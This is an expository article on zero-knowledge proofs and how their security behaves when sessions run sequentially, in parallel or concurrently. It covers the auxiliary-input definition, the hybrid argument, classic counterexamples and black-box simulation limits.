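# Zero-knowledge proofs under parallel and concurrent composition

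## Interactive proofs, zero knowledge and the ways sessions can overlap

A zero-knowledge proof is an interactive protocol in which a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) introduced the notion in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, and cryptographers now use such proofs as components of larger protocols. The early theory dealt with one run of a protocol at a time, but real systems execute many at once, and a protocol that is secure alone can fail when several runs overlap.

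Suppose Alice logs in to a server using a secret s. She has published f(s), where f is a one-way function, meaning that it is easy to compute but hard to invert. If she logs in by sending s, anyone who poses as the server once can log in as her from then on. *The Round-Complexity of Black-Box Concurrent Zero-Knowledge* (Rosen, 2003) describes the standard remedy, in which Alice proves in zero knowledge that she knows a secret matching the published value. But she will do this repeatedly, perhaps from two devices at once, and the servers may be colluding. Each run between one prover and one verifier is called a session, and each message in either direction is called a round.

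### Statements, witnesses and proofs

Most of these statements belong to the class NP. Every true statement in NP has a short piece of evidence, called a witness, that a computer can check quickly even if finding it would take impossibly long. For example, a graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some of them. It is three-colourable if each vertex can be given one of three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. The colouring is the witness. Sending it to the verifier proves that the graph is three-colourable, but also reveals the whole secret.

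The problems in BPP are at the other end, because an efficient randomised algorithm can solve them without help. They have trivial zero-knowledge proofs, in which the prover sends nothing and the verifier solves the problem alone. So a theorem that some kind of protocol exists "only for problems in BPP" means that it exists only for problems where the verifier doesn't need a prover. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A probability is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any such power.

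In an interactive proof both parties may toss coins, and the verifier must be efficient. Two conditions apply. Completeness requires that when the statement is true and both parties follow the protocol, the verifier accepts, except perhaps with negligible probability. Soundness concerns a false statement x and an arbitrary cheating prover P*:

Pr[ V accepts x after talking to P* ] ≤ ε, for every P*.

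The number ε is the soundness error. Authors differ on how small it must be for a protocol to count as a proof. Goldreich and Krawczyk, in *On the Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*, require a negligible error from the start, while others accept a constant such as one third and expect users to repeat the protocol.

The words "for every P*" cover provers with unlimited computing power, so no prover can cheat in a proof with probability greater than ε. An interactive argument has a weaker guarantee that covers only efficient provers, so it usually relies on some problem being hard to compute. Several remedies for overlapping sessions exist only as arguments.

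Goldreich and Oren (1994), in *Definitions and Properties of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*, proved that a zero-knowledge proof with no soundness error, meaning that the verifier never accepts a false statement, can exist only for problems that an efficient randomised algorithm can solve without a prover. They also proved that, if zero knowledge must hold against verifiers with outside information, the same limit applies to proofs in which the prover tosses no coins and to proofs with only two messages.

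### What it means to learn nothing

In the tutorial *Zero-Knowledge*, Goldreich explains that a proof is zero-knowledge if whatever someone can feasibly compute from it can also be feasibly computed from the assertion alone. This comparison avoids having to list the secrets that stay hidden, since such a list might miss one. The algorithm that computes from the assertion alone is called the simulator. It must produce what the verifier would have seen, without a witness or access to the prover.

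The verifier's view consists of the messages it receives and its own coin tosses. An example from Goldwasser and colleagues shows why the coin tosses must be included. Let n be the product of two large primes. The verifier picks a random number x and sends its square modulo n, and the prover answers with a random square root y of that square. Anyone can fake the messages alone by choosing y first and squaring it. But the verifier also knows x, which it chose using its coin tosses. The square has four roots, so half the time y is neither x nor −x, and then the greatest common divisor of x + y and n is one of the secret primes.

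Write V* for a verifier that may ignore its instructions, and View(x) for its view when it talks to the honest prover about x. A protocol is zero-knowledge if for every efficient V* there is an efficient simulator S such that, over all true statements x and for every efficient test D, the gap

| Pr[ D(View(x)) = 1 ] − Pr[ D(S(x)) = 1 ] |

is negligible in the length of x. The simulator need only be efficient on average, which allows it to retry until it succeeds. Notice that the honest verifier does not appear in the condition. Zero knowledge is a property of the prover's behaviour, and it has to survive every efficient way of talking to that prover.

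To define how closely the two distributions must agree, Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a judge who receives a sample and has to say which source it came from. In perfect zero knowledge the distributions are identical, so no judge can do better than chance. In statistical zero knowledge they differ by a negligible amount, so even a judge with unlimited time does only negligibly better than chance when given a polynomial amount of data. Computational zero knowledge, the version in the formula, allows the distributions to be far apart as long as no efficient judge can notice. For example, encryptions of 0 and of 1 form two sets of strings that don't overlap, but no efficient judge can tell which set a string belongs to without the key.

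A statistical zero-knowledge proof for any of the hardest problems in NP, such as three-colouring, would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of complexity classes above NP that most theorists expect to be infinite. Arguments avoid this obstacle. Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau found perfect zero-knowledge arguments for every NP statement, assuming that factoring is hard. Unless the hierarchy collapses, a protocol for these hardest problems can offer soundness against all-powerful provers or secrecy against all-powerful verifiers, but not both.

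### Proving that a graph has a three-colouring

The best-known example comes from *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson. It needs one tool, a commitment scheme, which works like a sealed envelope. The sender commits to a value by sending a message, and can later open the commitment by revealing the value and the random coins used to create that message. The scheme must be hiding, meaning that the receiver cannot learn the value before the commitment is opened, and binding, meaning that the sender cannot open the same commitment to two different values.

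*How To Construct Constant-Round Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems for NP* (Goldreich and Kahan, 1996) gives a simple construction for committing to a single bit v. Let f be a one-way function that permutes the strings of each length, and let b(s) be a bit that is easy to compute from s but hard to predict from f(s). The sender picks a random s and sends f(s) together with b(s) XOR v. To open the commitment, the sender reveals s. Only one s matches f(s), so only one v matches the message, and binding holds even against a sender with unlimited computing power. Hiding holds only against efficient receivers, because an unlimited one could invert f.

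The prover knows a colouring of a graph with m edges, and the verifier knows only the graph. They exchange three messages:

1. The prover shuffles the names of the three colours at random, then sends a separate commitment to the new colour of each vertex.
2. The verifier picks one edge at random and names it.
3. The prover opens the two commitments at the ends of that edge. The verifier accepts if the openings are valid and show two different colours out of the three.

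An honest prover always succeeds. If the graph has no three-colouring, then whatever the prover has sealed, at least one edge has a fault, either two equal colours or something that isn't a colour. Binding prevents the prover from repairing the fault after learning which edge the verifier chose. The verifier finds a fault with probability at least 1/m, where m is the number of edges, so the soundness error can be as high as 1 − 1/m. With 100 edges that is 0.99, so the protocol is useful only when repeated many times.

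The colouring stays secret because the verifier sees two different colours in a random order, with all six ordered pairs equally likely, and it could have picked such a pair at random itself. The prover must reshuffle the colours each time. If it kept the same colour names through several sessions, a verifier could ask about a different edge in each and piece the colouring together.

Three-colouring is NP-complete, so an efficient procedure can turn any NP statement into a graph that is three-colourable exactly when the statement is true. The standard translations also convert the witness, so a prover who holds a witness for the original statement can run the three-colouring protocol efficiently. Every NP statement therefore has a zero-knowledge proof if secure commitments exist, and one-way functions are enough to build them.

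### Guessing the edge and rewinding

Proving zero knowledge takes more than observing that the verifier could have written down the two colours itself. A cheating verifier may choose its edge based on the commitments, and the simulator must imitate this without knowing any colouring. Goldreich and colleagues solve the problem by having the simulator guess the edge before it makes the commitments.

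The simulator fixes the coins of V* and picks a random edge as its guess. It commits to two different random colours at the ends of this edge and to a dummy value, 0, at every other vertex, then sends the commitments to V*. If V* names the guessed edge, the simulator opens the two commitments and has a complete transcript. If V* names any other edge, opening the commitments would expose a dummy value, so the simulator rewinds V* to its state before the commitments arrived, makes a new guess and commits afresh. Neither the output nor the restored state of V* contains any trace of the failed attempts.

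With 100 edges, a guess succeeds about once in 100 tries. This holds whether V* always asks for edge 17 or calculates the edge from the commitments by a complicated rule, because the commitments hide which edge the simulator has prepared. If V* avoided the prepared edge noticeably more often than chance would predict, it could be used to break the commitments. The number of tries varies, but the chance of 1,000 failures in a row is only about 1 in 23,000.

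The simulated transcript has commitments to 0s where a real one has commitments to colours, so we must show that no efficient test can tell them apart. Suppose one could. If we start from the simulated commitments and replace the 0s with the true colours one vertex at a time, at least one replacement must account for 1/n or more of the test's advantage, where n is the number of vertices. That replacement changes the content of a single commitment, so the test can distinguish two committed values, which the hiding property rules out. The simulator never uses the true colouring, but the hypothetical attacker in this argument has it built in, so Goldreich and colleagues require commitments that are secure against attackers with built-in advice.

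The simulator therefore does about m times the work of a real session on average. Goldreich and colleagues call this ratio the knowledge tightness of a protocol and wanted it to be a constant. A verifier who could produce a view alone in one second has learned very little from a session. If the simulation takes a year, the protocol may still meet the definition as inputs grow, but this gives less assurance that the verifier has learned little.

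The simulator can produce an accepting transcript without a witness because it can rewind the verifier and change its first message after seeing the challenge. A cheating prover can't do this in a live session, where it gets only one attempt, so the simulator's success doesn't contradict soundness. Rewinding is the simulator's only advantage here, and overlapping sessions make it much harder to use.

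The simulator above is called black-box because it never examines how V* works. It sends messages, reads the replies and rewinds, and the same simulator works for every verifier. Goldreich and Oren observed that every zero-knowledge proof they knew of was of this type, and they found it hard to imagine another. Nine years later, Rosen's thesis reported a method by Boaz Barak that uses the verifier's code. Many of the negative results rule out only black-box simulators.

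The protocol is also public-coin (the older term is Arthur–Merlin), meaning that every message from the honest verifier is a fresh random string, here the name of an edge. Other protocols require the verifier to keep its coin tosses secret. To test a claim that two graphs differ by more than the names of their vertices, the verifier can secretly pick one of them, rename its vertices at random and ask the prover which graph it picked. A prover who could see that coin toss would answer correctly even if the claim were false. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed that secret coins do not enlarge the set of statements that interactive proofs can prove. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff nevertheless conjectured that secret coins matter for zero knowledge.

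### Three schedules for two sessions

Let A and B be two sessions of the three-colouring protocol, each with three messages: the commitments, the edge and the opening. Time runs downwards.

| Step | Sequential | Parallel | Concurrent (one possibility) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: commitments | A and B: commitments | A: commitments |
| 2 | A: edge | A and B: edges | B: commitments |
| 3 | A: opening | A and B: openings | B: edge |
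| 4 | B: commitments | | B: opening |
| 5 | B: edge | | A: edge |
| 6 | B: opening | | A: opening |

In sequential composition, one session ends before the next begins. In parallel composition, the sessions run in lockstep. Goldreich and Krawczyk formulate this as a combined protocol whose i-th message consists of the i-th messages of all the sessions. With two sessions, the verifier sees both sets of commitments before it chooses either edge, so a simulator has to guess both edges at once. Guessing every edge becomes infeasible as the number of sessions grows.

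In concurrent composition the adversary picks the order of the messages, and can do so while the sessions are running, based on what it has seen. The last column shows session B running from start to finish inside session A, so the verifier can base its edge in A on everything that happened in B. Two sessions of three messages can interleave in 20 ways, only two of which are sequential. For ten such sessions the number of orders is about 4 × 10²⁴. A protocol that withstands every concurrent schedule also withstands sequential and parallel ones, since these are among the adversary's options. However, a protocol can withstand both and still fail under some other concurrent schedule.

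Rosen distinguishes composition from repetition, which are easy to confuse because their diagrams look alike. In repetition, a single prover runs many copies as parts of one larger proof and can abandon them all if the verifier misbehaves in one. In composition, each session has a prover who acts independently and knows nothing of the others, while one adversary may control all the verifiers, so misbehaviour in one session has no consequences in another. The designer also does not know how many sessions there will be. The usual definition fixes the protocol first and then lets the adversary open any number of sessions up to a polynomial in the security parameter, which sets the scale of the whole system, such as the length of its keys.

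### What a designer has to settle first

Whether a protocol is safe in many sessions depends on which guarantee is meant. Secrecy protects the prover's witness from the verifiers, and soundness protects the verifier from accepting false statements. Overlap between sessions can break either guarantee while the other still holds. A third guarantee, independence between sessions, concerns a party who acts as the verifier in one session and the prover in another. Suppose that Mallory poses as a server to Alice while logging in to the real server under Alice's name, and relays each message between them. The server accepts Mallory as Alice, even though Mallory never learns Alice's secret and zero knowledge holds in both sessions.

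The designer must also specify the adversary. Soundness requires a proof if a cheating prover might have unlimited computing power; otherwise an argument is enough. For secrecy, the designer must ask whether the verifiers can pool what they see, and how much they already know when a session starts. It is prudent to assume that they know a good deal, because a proof inside a larger protocol begins after the parties have already exchanged other messages.

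Who controls the order of messages depends on how the system is built. A prover can make its sessions sequential by refusing to open a second until the first has ended, but other verifiers then have to wait. It can enforce lockstep by sending its messages in batches, though a single slow verifier will then delay the rest. Both measures require someone who can see all the sessions. When the provers are separate machines or people, Rosen considers it unrealistic and undesirable to expect them to coordinate, so the security analysis has to let the adversary control the schedule.

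## Running sessions one after another: the auxiliary-input definition

The definition of zero knowledge given above, which Goldwasser and colleagues first published in 1985, allows protocols that are safe in the first session but leak a secret in the second, even when the first ends before the second begins. In that definition, the simulator starts with only the statement. This matches a verifier in its first session, but in its second session the verifier also has the transcript of the first.

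Several researchers noticed the gap soon after 1985. Uriel Feige and Adi Shamir proposed a protocol that they expected to fail, and Goldreich and Krawczyk developed the idea into a proof.

### A protocol that leaks the second time

The counterexample uses a set Sₙ for each statement length n. Its members are strings of 4n bits, and it has two properties:

- It is evasive. An efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of producing a member, even if we give it any n-bit string as a hint.
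- It is pseudorandom. No efficient test can tell a random member from a random string of 4n bits.

Such sets can be proved to exist without any unproven assumption. A prover with unlimited computing power can list all the members of Sₙ, so it can recognise one or pick one at random. The protocol also needs a function K that assigns a bit K(x) to every string x and that no efficient randomised algorithm can compute.

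The statement to be proved is trivial, namely that x is a string of bits, and the verifier always accepts. Let n be the length of x. The parties exchange two messages:

1. The verifier sends a random string s of 4n bits.
2. The prover checks whether s is in Sₙ. If it is, the prover sends K(x). If not, the prover sends a random member of Sₙ.

A member of Sₙ works like a password, and the prover gives one to anybody who doesn't have it.

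A single session is zero-knowledge. Because the set is evasive, a cheating verifier almost never sends a member of it, so the simulator can ignore that case. It only has to imitate the prover's other reply, which it does by sending a random string of 4n bits. Because the set is pseudorandom, no efficient test can distinguish this string from the prover's reply.

In the next session the verifier sends back the string it received, and the prover replies with K(x). No efficient simulator can imitate this pair of sessions. A test with the correct bit built in could detect a wrong one, so the simulator would have to output the correct bit almost every time, which would make it an efficient algorithm for K. The set depends only on the length n, so the verifier can use a single password to obtain K(x′) for every x′ of that length.

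The password is useless to every efficient algorithm, which is all the 1985 definition requires. But the verifier takes it to a prover that is not efficient and can tell a real password from a random string. If we simulate the sessions separately and join the results, the simulated verifier presents a fake password and gets another long string back, whereas the real verifier gets a single bit.

This protocol isn't meant for practical use, but it shows that proving a protocol zero-knowledge in the 1985 sense doesn't by itself justify running it twice. Goldreich and Krawczyk add that the same modification works on a zero-knowledge proof for any other kind of statement. Daniel Simon independently found another counterexample, which assumes that secure encryption exists.

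### Letting the verifier bring outside information

The repair is to give the verifier an extra input z, called the auxiliary input, which may contain anything it learned beforehand. The simulator receives the same z. Goldreich and Oren call a protocol auxiliary-input zero-knowledge if for every efficient V\* there is an efficient simulator S such that, for every efficient test D, the gap

| Pr[ D(View(x, z)) = 1 ] − Pr[ D(S(x, z)) = 1 ] |

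is negligible in the length of x, for all true statements x and all strings z. Here View(x, z) is what V\* sees when it starts with z. The order of the conditions matters, because one simulator has to work for every z. Both V\* and S must run in time polynomial in the length of x, so they can read only a limited part of a very long z.

The definition guarantees that the session adds nothing to what the verifier already knew, however much that was. A verifier who starts with the witness still has it afterwards, and the simulator has it too. The honest verifier doesn't use the auxiliary input z, which is there only to model cheating verifiers.

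The password protocol fails this definition after a single session. V\* can send z as its message. If z is a member of Sₙ, the real reply is one bit, and if z is a random string, the real reply is almost always 4n bits long. A simulator would have to reproduce this difference, so we could use the simulator to tell members of Sₙ from random strings. This is impossible because Sₙ is pseudorandom.

Sequential sessions were only part of the motivation for the auxiliary-input definition. Goldwasser and colleagues also wanted a zero-knowledge proof to replace a trusted person who vouches for a fact partway through a larger protocol, when the verifier already holds earlier messages. This stronger definition is now standard. Block (2026) presents it as in some sense the "right" definition in *CS 594*, a lecture from a graduate cryptography course.

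The auxiliary-input definition is also easy to satisfy. Goldreich and Oren proved that every protocol with a black-box simulator is auxiliary-input zero-knowledge. A verifier V\* that holds a particular z can be treated as another verifier with z written into its program, so the same simulator works for it. The three-colouring protocol has such a simulator, so it meets the definition without any change.

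### The hybrid argument

By Goldreich and Oren's sequential composition theorem, auxiliary-input zero-knowledge protocols run one after another form a combined protocol that is also auxiliary-input zero-knowledge. Suppose one protocol runs k times against a cheating verifier V\*.

The proof begins with a verifier that can start in the middle. Call it V′. Its auxiliary input is a history, consisting of the original z, the coin tosses of V\* and all the prover's messages so far. V′ uses the history to put V\* back into the state it had reached, then plays one more session. Since V′ is an efficient verifier with an auxiliary input, the definition supplies a simulator S′ for it. To simulate all k sessions, we start with the history h₀, which contains z and fresh coins but no messages, and compute

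h₁ = S′(x, h₀), h₂ = S′(x, h₁), …, hₖ = S′(x, hₖ₋₁).

Each simulated session becomes part of the auxiliary input for the next one.

It remains to show that no efficient test can tell the result from k real sessions. Comparing them directly is difficult because they differ everywhere, so the proof goes through a series of mixtures, called hybrids. In the hybrid Hᵢ, the first i sessions are real and the rest are simulated. With three sessions there are four hybrids:

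| Hybrid | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H₀ | simulated | simulated | simulated |
| H₁ | real | simulated | simulated |
| H₂ | real | real | simulated |
| H₃ | real | real | real |

Suppose that a test D can tell H₀ from Hₖ. By the triangle inequality, its advantage is at most the sum of its advantages over the k neighbouring pairs:

| Pr[ D(Hₖ) = 1 ] − Pr[ D(H₀) = 1 ] | ≤ Σᵢ | Pr[ D(Hᵢ) = 1 ] − Pr[ D(Hᵢ₋₁) = 1 ] |, for i from 1 to k.

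If D has advantage δ overall, it has advantage at least δ/k on some neighbouring pair, say Hᵢ₋₁ and Hᵢ. Both are generated in the same way, except that session i is simulated in Hᵢ₋₁ and real in Hᵢ. We can therefore turn D into a test for a single session. Given a transcript of session i, the new test runs S′ to produce the later sessions, then runs D on everything.

The test cannot produce the earlier sessions itself, because they are real in both hybrids and it has no prover. However, D's advantage on this pair is an average over the possible histories of the first i − 1 sessions, so at least one history h\* gives an advantage no smaller than the average. We fix h\* and supply it as the auxiliary input. D then distinguishes a real session of V′ from a simulated one with advantage at least δ/k. The definition allows only a negligible advantage, so δ is at most k times a negligible quantity,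 which is still negligible when k is polynomial.

The last step doesn't work under the 1985 definition, because a simulator that accepts no auxiliary input can't be given h\*. The order of the table also matters, because if the simulated sessions came first, the new test would have to finish the real ones by itself, and it can't run a prover with unlimited computing power.

This theorem lets a user safely repeat the three-colouring protocol until the soundness error is small. For a graph with 100 edges, the soundness error after k sessions is at most 0.99ᵏ, which falls below 2⁻⁴⁰ (about one in a trillion) after 2,759 sessions of three rounds each, or 8,277 rounds. The simulator's total work is just the sum of its work for each session. Running the sessions in parallel would take only three rounds, but Goldreich and Krawczyk give another counterexample in which two parallel sessions leak knowledge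 even though each protocol is auxiliary-input zero-knowledge.

When the protocols differ, the theorem covers any fixed number of them, and it covers a growing number of sessions as long as they all come from a fixed, finite collection. It can fail for an infinite collection. For example, protocol i could reveal the witness on all statements up to length i and be safe on longer ones. Each protocol would meet the definition, which concerns only what happens as statements grow. But if we ran the first n protocols on statements of length n, the nth would always reveal its witness.

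### When the prover is efficient

The prover in the password protocol needs unlimited computing power, but real provers are ordinary programs that hold a witness. In *Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proofs with Efficient Provers*, Birrell and Vadhan (2009) asked whether the 1985 definition is good enough for such provers. The answer depends on what information the test D has.

In the usual version, D may have any advice built in, including the prover's witness. Birrell and Vadhan proved that an efficient-prover protocol then remains zero-knowledge over any constant number of sequential sessions on the same statement. The result also holds if D is a fixed algorithm that receives the witness as an input. Their proof simulates the earlier sessions and runs the last one for real. This order fails for an unlimited prover, but it works here because D can use the witness to run the prover itself.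 If the prover's behaviour in the last session could reveal that the earlier sessions were simulated, D could detect this too.

The proof covers only a constant number of sessions because of the simulator's running time. Without auxiliary input, the verifier for each session can't receive the simulated history as input, so it has to generate that history by running the simulator for all the earlier sessions, which nests the simulators inside one another. If each simulator takes 100 times as long as the verifier it simulates, simulating ten sessions takes 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as long as running one session. Under the auxiliary-input definition, chaining ten simulators requires only about 1,000 times the work of one session. Birrell and Vadhan left open whether another proof could handle a growing number of sessions.

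If D sees only the statement and has no advice, two sessions can break the guarantee, provided that some problem in NP has no efficient randomised algorithm. The counterexample is a password protocol for an efficient prover. The prover holds two secret numbers a and b, and a string s of 4n bits is a password if the first 5n/4 bits of a·s + b are zero, with the arithmetic done in a finite field. The prover can check a password with one multiplication, and can create one by choosing a result that begins with enough zeros and solving for s. For most choices of a and b, an efficient algorithm with only n bits of outside information can neither find nor recognise a password, and the statement x supplies only n bits.

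The prover also holds a secret w, which it sends to anyone who presents a password. As before, a verifier gets a password in one session and presents it in the next. If x describes a logical circuit and w is an input that makes the circuit output 1, the verifier learns a solution to an NP-complete problem. A simulator for both sessions would have to find such solutions efficiently, which the assumption rules out.

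The single session counts as zero-knowledge only because D lacks a and b. A test that had them could immediately distinguish the simulator's random string from a password. Birrell and Vadhan summarise the two results informally by saying that zero-knowledge under the 1985 definition is preserved over a constant number of sequential sessions if and only if the tests are at least as powerful as the prover. They also acknowledge a weakness in the counterexample. There may be no efficient way to check that the prover's secret numbers are of the right kind, whereas an ordinary NP witness is easy to check.

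The positive result covers proving the same statement a few times, but not proving different statements or using a proof inside another protocol. Birrell and Vadhan still recommend auxiliary-input zero knowledge for most purposes.

### What to check before running many sessions

A reader checking whether a protocol stays zero-knowledge in sequential sessions can start by looking for the auxiliary input in its security claim. The claim should say that the simulator works for every string the verifier might already hold, or else the proof should use a black-box simulator, which gives the same guarantee. If the protocol relies on a random oracle, an idealised random function that all parties can query, the auxiliary input must be allowed to depend on the oracle, because otherwise zero knowledge can again fail in sequential sessions.

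If no test has an advantage greater than ε against one session, the hybrid argument limits the advantage against k sessions to kε. To keep the total advantage to at most 2⁻⁴⁰ over a million sessions (about 2²⁰), this bound requires ε ≤ 2⁻⁶⁰. The single-session limit ε must hold for tests somewhat slower than those run against all k sessions, because the test in the proof also simulates up to k − 1 further sessions.

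This arithmetic doesn't appear in asymptotic claims, but it matters when ε is a fixed number, such as one estimated by experiment while training a neural network to be a zero-knowledge prover. With ε = 0.01, the bound reaches 1 after 100 sessions, so it no longer guarantees anything.

The actual leak may grow more slowly than the bound. Suppose each session outputs a bit that matches a secret bit 51% of the time, while the simulator outputs a fair coin toss. The verifier learns almost nothing from one session, but a majority vote over 10,000 sessions gives the secret bit with probability about 98%. Goldwasser and colleagues pointed out in 1985 that a small difference between two distributions may become much easier to detect with more samples, and that this affects whether a protocol can safely be run again with the same secret key.

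## Running sessions in parallel: why zero knowledge fails

Repeating the three-colouring protocol one session at a time is safe but slow. For a graph with 100 edges, the verifier needs 1,380 sessions to push the soundness error below 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. In sequence, these sessions take 4,140 rounds, or almost seven minutes if each message takes a tenth of a second to arrive. In parallel, they take three rounds and less than a second. The soundness error is the same, because a false statement leaves a faulty edge in every session and the verifier picks its edges independently.

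Simulation is much harder in parallel. In sequence, the simulator needs about 100 tries per session and never has to redo a finished session, so 1,380 sessions take about 138,000 tries. In parallel, the verifier names all 1,380 edges in one message after seeing all the commitments, so the simulator has to guess every edge correctly in the same attempt, which takes about 100¹³⁸⁰ tries. It can't keep the sessions it guessed correctly and redo the others, because a cheating verifier may change every edge when a single commitment changes.

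Small batches are still feasible. With three copies at a time, the simulator needs about a million tries per batch. The whole proof then has 460 batches and 1,380 rounds, a third of the original number, and the simulator makes about 460 million tries.

The failure of this simulator doesn't prove that every simulator fails. According to Goldreich and Krawczyk, researchers asked repeatedly in the early years whether the parallel versions of the first protocols were zero-knowledge, and Silvio Micali was one of the few who strongly objected to the intuition that they were. A short counterexample refutes the general claim that running zero-knowledge protocols in parallel always preserves zero knowledge. It took much longer to settle whether this holds for natural protocols such as three-colouring.

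### Two protocols that are safe only apart

The counterexample to the general claim extends the password protocol from the sequential case. That protocol had one set of passwords for each statement length, so a verifier could hold a password as auxiliary input. For statements of length n, Goldreich and Krawczyk replace the single set with 2ⁿ pseudorandom sets, S₁, S₂ and so on, each containing 2ⁿ strings of 4n bits. Given a random index i, an efficient algorithm has a negligible chance of producing a member of Sᵢ, even with advice prepared in advance. For n = 100, advice that lists passwords for a few thousand sets would almost never cover a random one, because there are about 10³⁰ sets.

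As before, K(x) is a bit that no efficient algorithm can compute. The two protocols have five steps each, some of them empty to keep the sessions in lockstep:

| Step | First protocol | Second protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prover sends a random index i | |
| 2 | | Verifier sends a random index j |
| 3 | | Prover sends a random member r of Sⱼ |
| 4 | Verifier sends a random string s | |
| 5 | If s is in Sᵢ, prover sends K(x) | |

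Each protocol is zero-knowledge by itself, even against verifiers with auxiliary input. In the first, the verifier can't find a member of Sᵢ, so the simulator sends a random index and leaves step 5 empty. In the second, the simulator sends a random string in place of r.

When the two sessions run in parallel, a cheating verifier waits for i in the first session and sends it as j in the second. The prover in the second session replies with a member of Sᵢ. The verifier presents this string in the first session and receives K(x). An efficient simulator for the pair would give an efficient algorithm for computing K, and no such algorithm exists.

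The attack needs both sessions to be open at once. If the second protocol runs first, the verifier must choose j before it sees i, and the two match with probability only 2⁻ⁿ. If the first protocol runs first, it has ended by the time the verifier gets the password, and its next session will use a new index. The example is therefore consistent with Goldreich and Oren's sequential composition theorem. We can combine the two protocols into one by letting the verifier first choose which of them to run. Zero knowledge then fails when two copies of the combined protocol run in parallel.

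### Stealing a secret from an efficient prover

This counterexample needs no unproven assumption, but its prover needs unlimited computing power to recognise a password. *Witness Indistinguishable and Witness Hiding Protocols* (Feige and Shamir, 1990) gives an example with an efficient prover. The statement consists of a prime p and two numbers g and x, and the witness is the discrete logarithm of x, the unique w with gʷ = x modulo p. Computing w from p, g and x is believed to be hard.

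The example starts from an ordinary zero-knowledge proof of knowledge. Such a proof shows that the prover knows w, in the sense that an algorithm able to rewind the prover could extract w from it. Feige and Shamir build a new protocol around it:

1. The verifier tries to guess w. It sends 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.
2. After a 0, the prover gives the ordinary proof that it knows w.
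3. After a 1, the roles are reversed. The verifier proves that it knows w, and if the prover is convinced, it sends w to the verifier.

An honest verifier almost always sends 0. A cheating verifier can send 1 without having guessed w, but it gets w only if it first proves that it knows w. The simulator can then rewind the verifier to extract w, and send w back. The verifier therefore learns nothing new from a single session.

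In two parallel sessions, the verifier sends 0 to one prover and 1 to the other, then relays messages between them. The first prover's proof convinces the second, which then sends w. Two colluding servers could steal Alice's secret this way if she were logging in from two devices at once. They could not use a recording of an earlier session, because the second prover issues its own challenges and someone who knows w has to answer them live.

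The example depends on w being unique. If x had several witnesses, the prover's reply after a 1 could reveal which one it held, so even one session might leak information.

Birrell and Vadhan built a similar example on a different assumption, that key agreement exists, meaning two parties can exchange messages in public and end up with a shared key that an eavesdropper can't compute. The statement is the transcript of such an exchange, and either party's coin tosses count as a witness. The witness is no longer unique, but all witnesses lead to the same key, so the prover reveals the key instead of the witness. The example needs an efficient way to check that the transcript is valid, because otherwise the two parties' coins could give different keys and the simulator might send the wrong one. Many schemes, including Diffie–Hellman key exchange, allow this check. In the full version of their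 paper, they derive both examples from one condition, that all the witnesses for a statement determine some value that is hard to compute from the statement. They left open whether one-way functions alone are enough for an example of this kind.

### Turning the simulator into a decision procedure

These examples prevent anyone from inferring that a protocol is safe in parallel just because each session is safe. However, their provers follow an instruction that no sensible designer would include, which is to reveal a secret to anyone who passes a test. The three-colouring prover has no such instruction. To deal with natural protocols, Goldreich and Krawczyk proved two limits on black-box simulation. Both concern protocols with negligible soundness error:

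- Only problems in BPP have three-round black-box zero-knowledge proofs.
- Only problems in BPP have public-coin black-box zero-knowledge proofs with a constant number of rounds, meaning a number that doesn't grow with the statement.

Running enough copies of the three-colouring protocol in parallel gives a three-round, public-coin protocol with negligible soundness error, so both theorems apply to it. Since three-colouring is NP-complete, a black-box simulator for this protocol would give an efficient randomised algorithm for every problem in NP. A single copy is exempt from the theorems only because its soundness error is so large.

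We can see why the theorems hold from a three-round public-coin protocol, in which the prover sends a message α, the verifier replies with a random string β, and the prover finishes with γ. A black-box simulator makes at most t tries, each time sending the verifier a message α and reading the reply. We can use this simulator to decide, without a prover, whether a statement x is true. We run it on x and play the verifier ourselves, answering each new α with a fresh random string and each repeated α with the same string as before. We accept x if the simulator ends with a conversation that the honest verifier would accept.

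Suppose first that x is true. Consider a cheating verifier that computes its challenge as β = h(α), where h is a hash function chosen at random from a family whose values on any t inputs are uniform and independent. The honest prover sends only one α, so the challenge it receives is uniformly random, and it convinces this verifier as often as it convinces the honest one. The simulator has to match that success. In t tries it receives only independent random strings, as it does in our procedure, so our procedure accepts x too. Rewinding doesn't help the simulator, because each new α produces a new random challenge.

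Suppose x is false and our procedure still accepts it with noticeable probability. A cheating prover could then use the simulator against a real verifier. It picks i between 1 and t and runs the simulator in private, making up every reply except the i-th. It sends the i-th message α to the real verifier and passes the real reply to the simulator. If the simulator's final conversation uses this α, the prover sends the matching γ and the verifier accepts. The choice of i is right with probability at least 1/t. If the simulator made 1,000 tries and succeeded half the time, the cheating prover would succeed with probability at least 1/2,000, which contradicts negligible soundness error.

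In a longer public-coin protocol, the cheating prover must choose i correctly for each of the verifier's messages. With 1,000 tries, it is right about once in a million attempts for two messages and about once in 10³⁰ for ten. The chance is still one over a polynomial when the number of rounds is constant, but it becomes negligible as the number of rounds grows. For three-round protocols with secret coins, we choose random coins for the verifier and compute β from them. This works because the verifier sends only one message. In a protocol with more rounds, the simulator may query how the real verifier would continue from an alternative α, and the answer would depend on coins that the cheating prover can't see.

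The proof also shows roughly how the simulator's work must grow as the soundness error shrinks. In a three-round protocol with soundness error ε, our procedure accepts a false statement with probability at most tε, so if the problem is hard, the simulator must make on the order of 1/ε tries. With ε = 2⁻²⁰ that is about a million, which a computer can manage, so the theorem doesn't rule out every useful parallel proof with a fixed error. Twenty parallel copies of a protocol with only two possible challenges would come close to this bound. A simulator that guesses the edges in the three-colouring protocol needs far more tries, because that protocol needs many more copies and each has 100 possible challenges.

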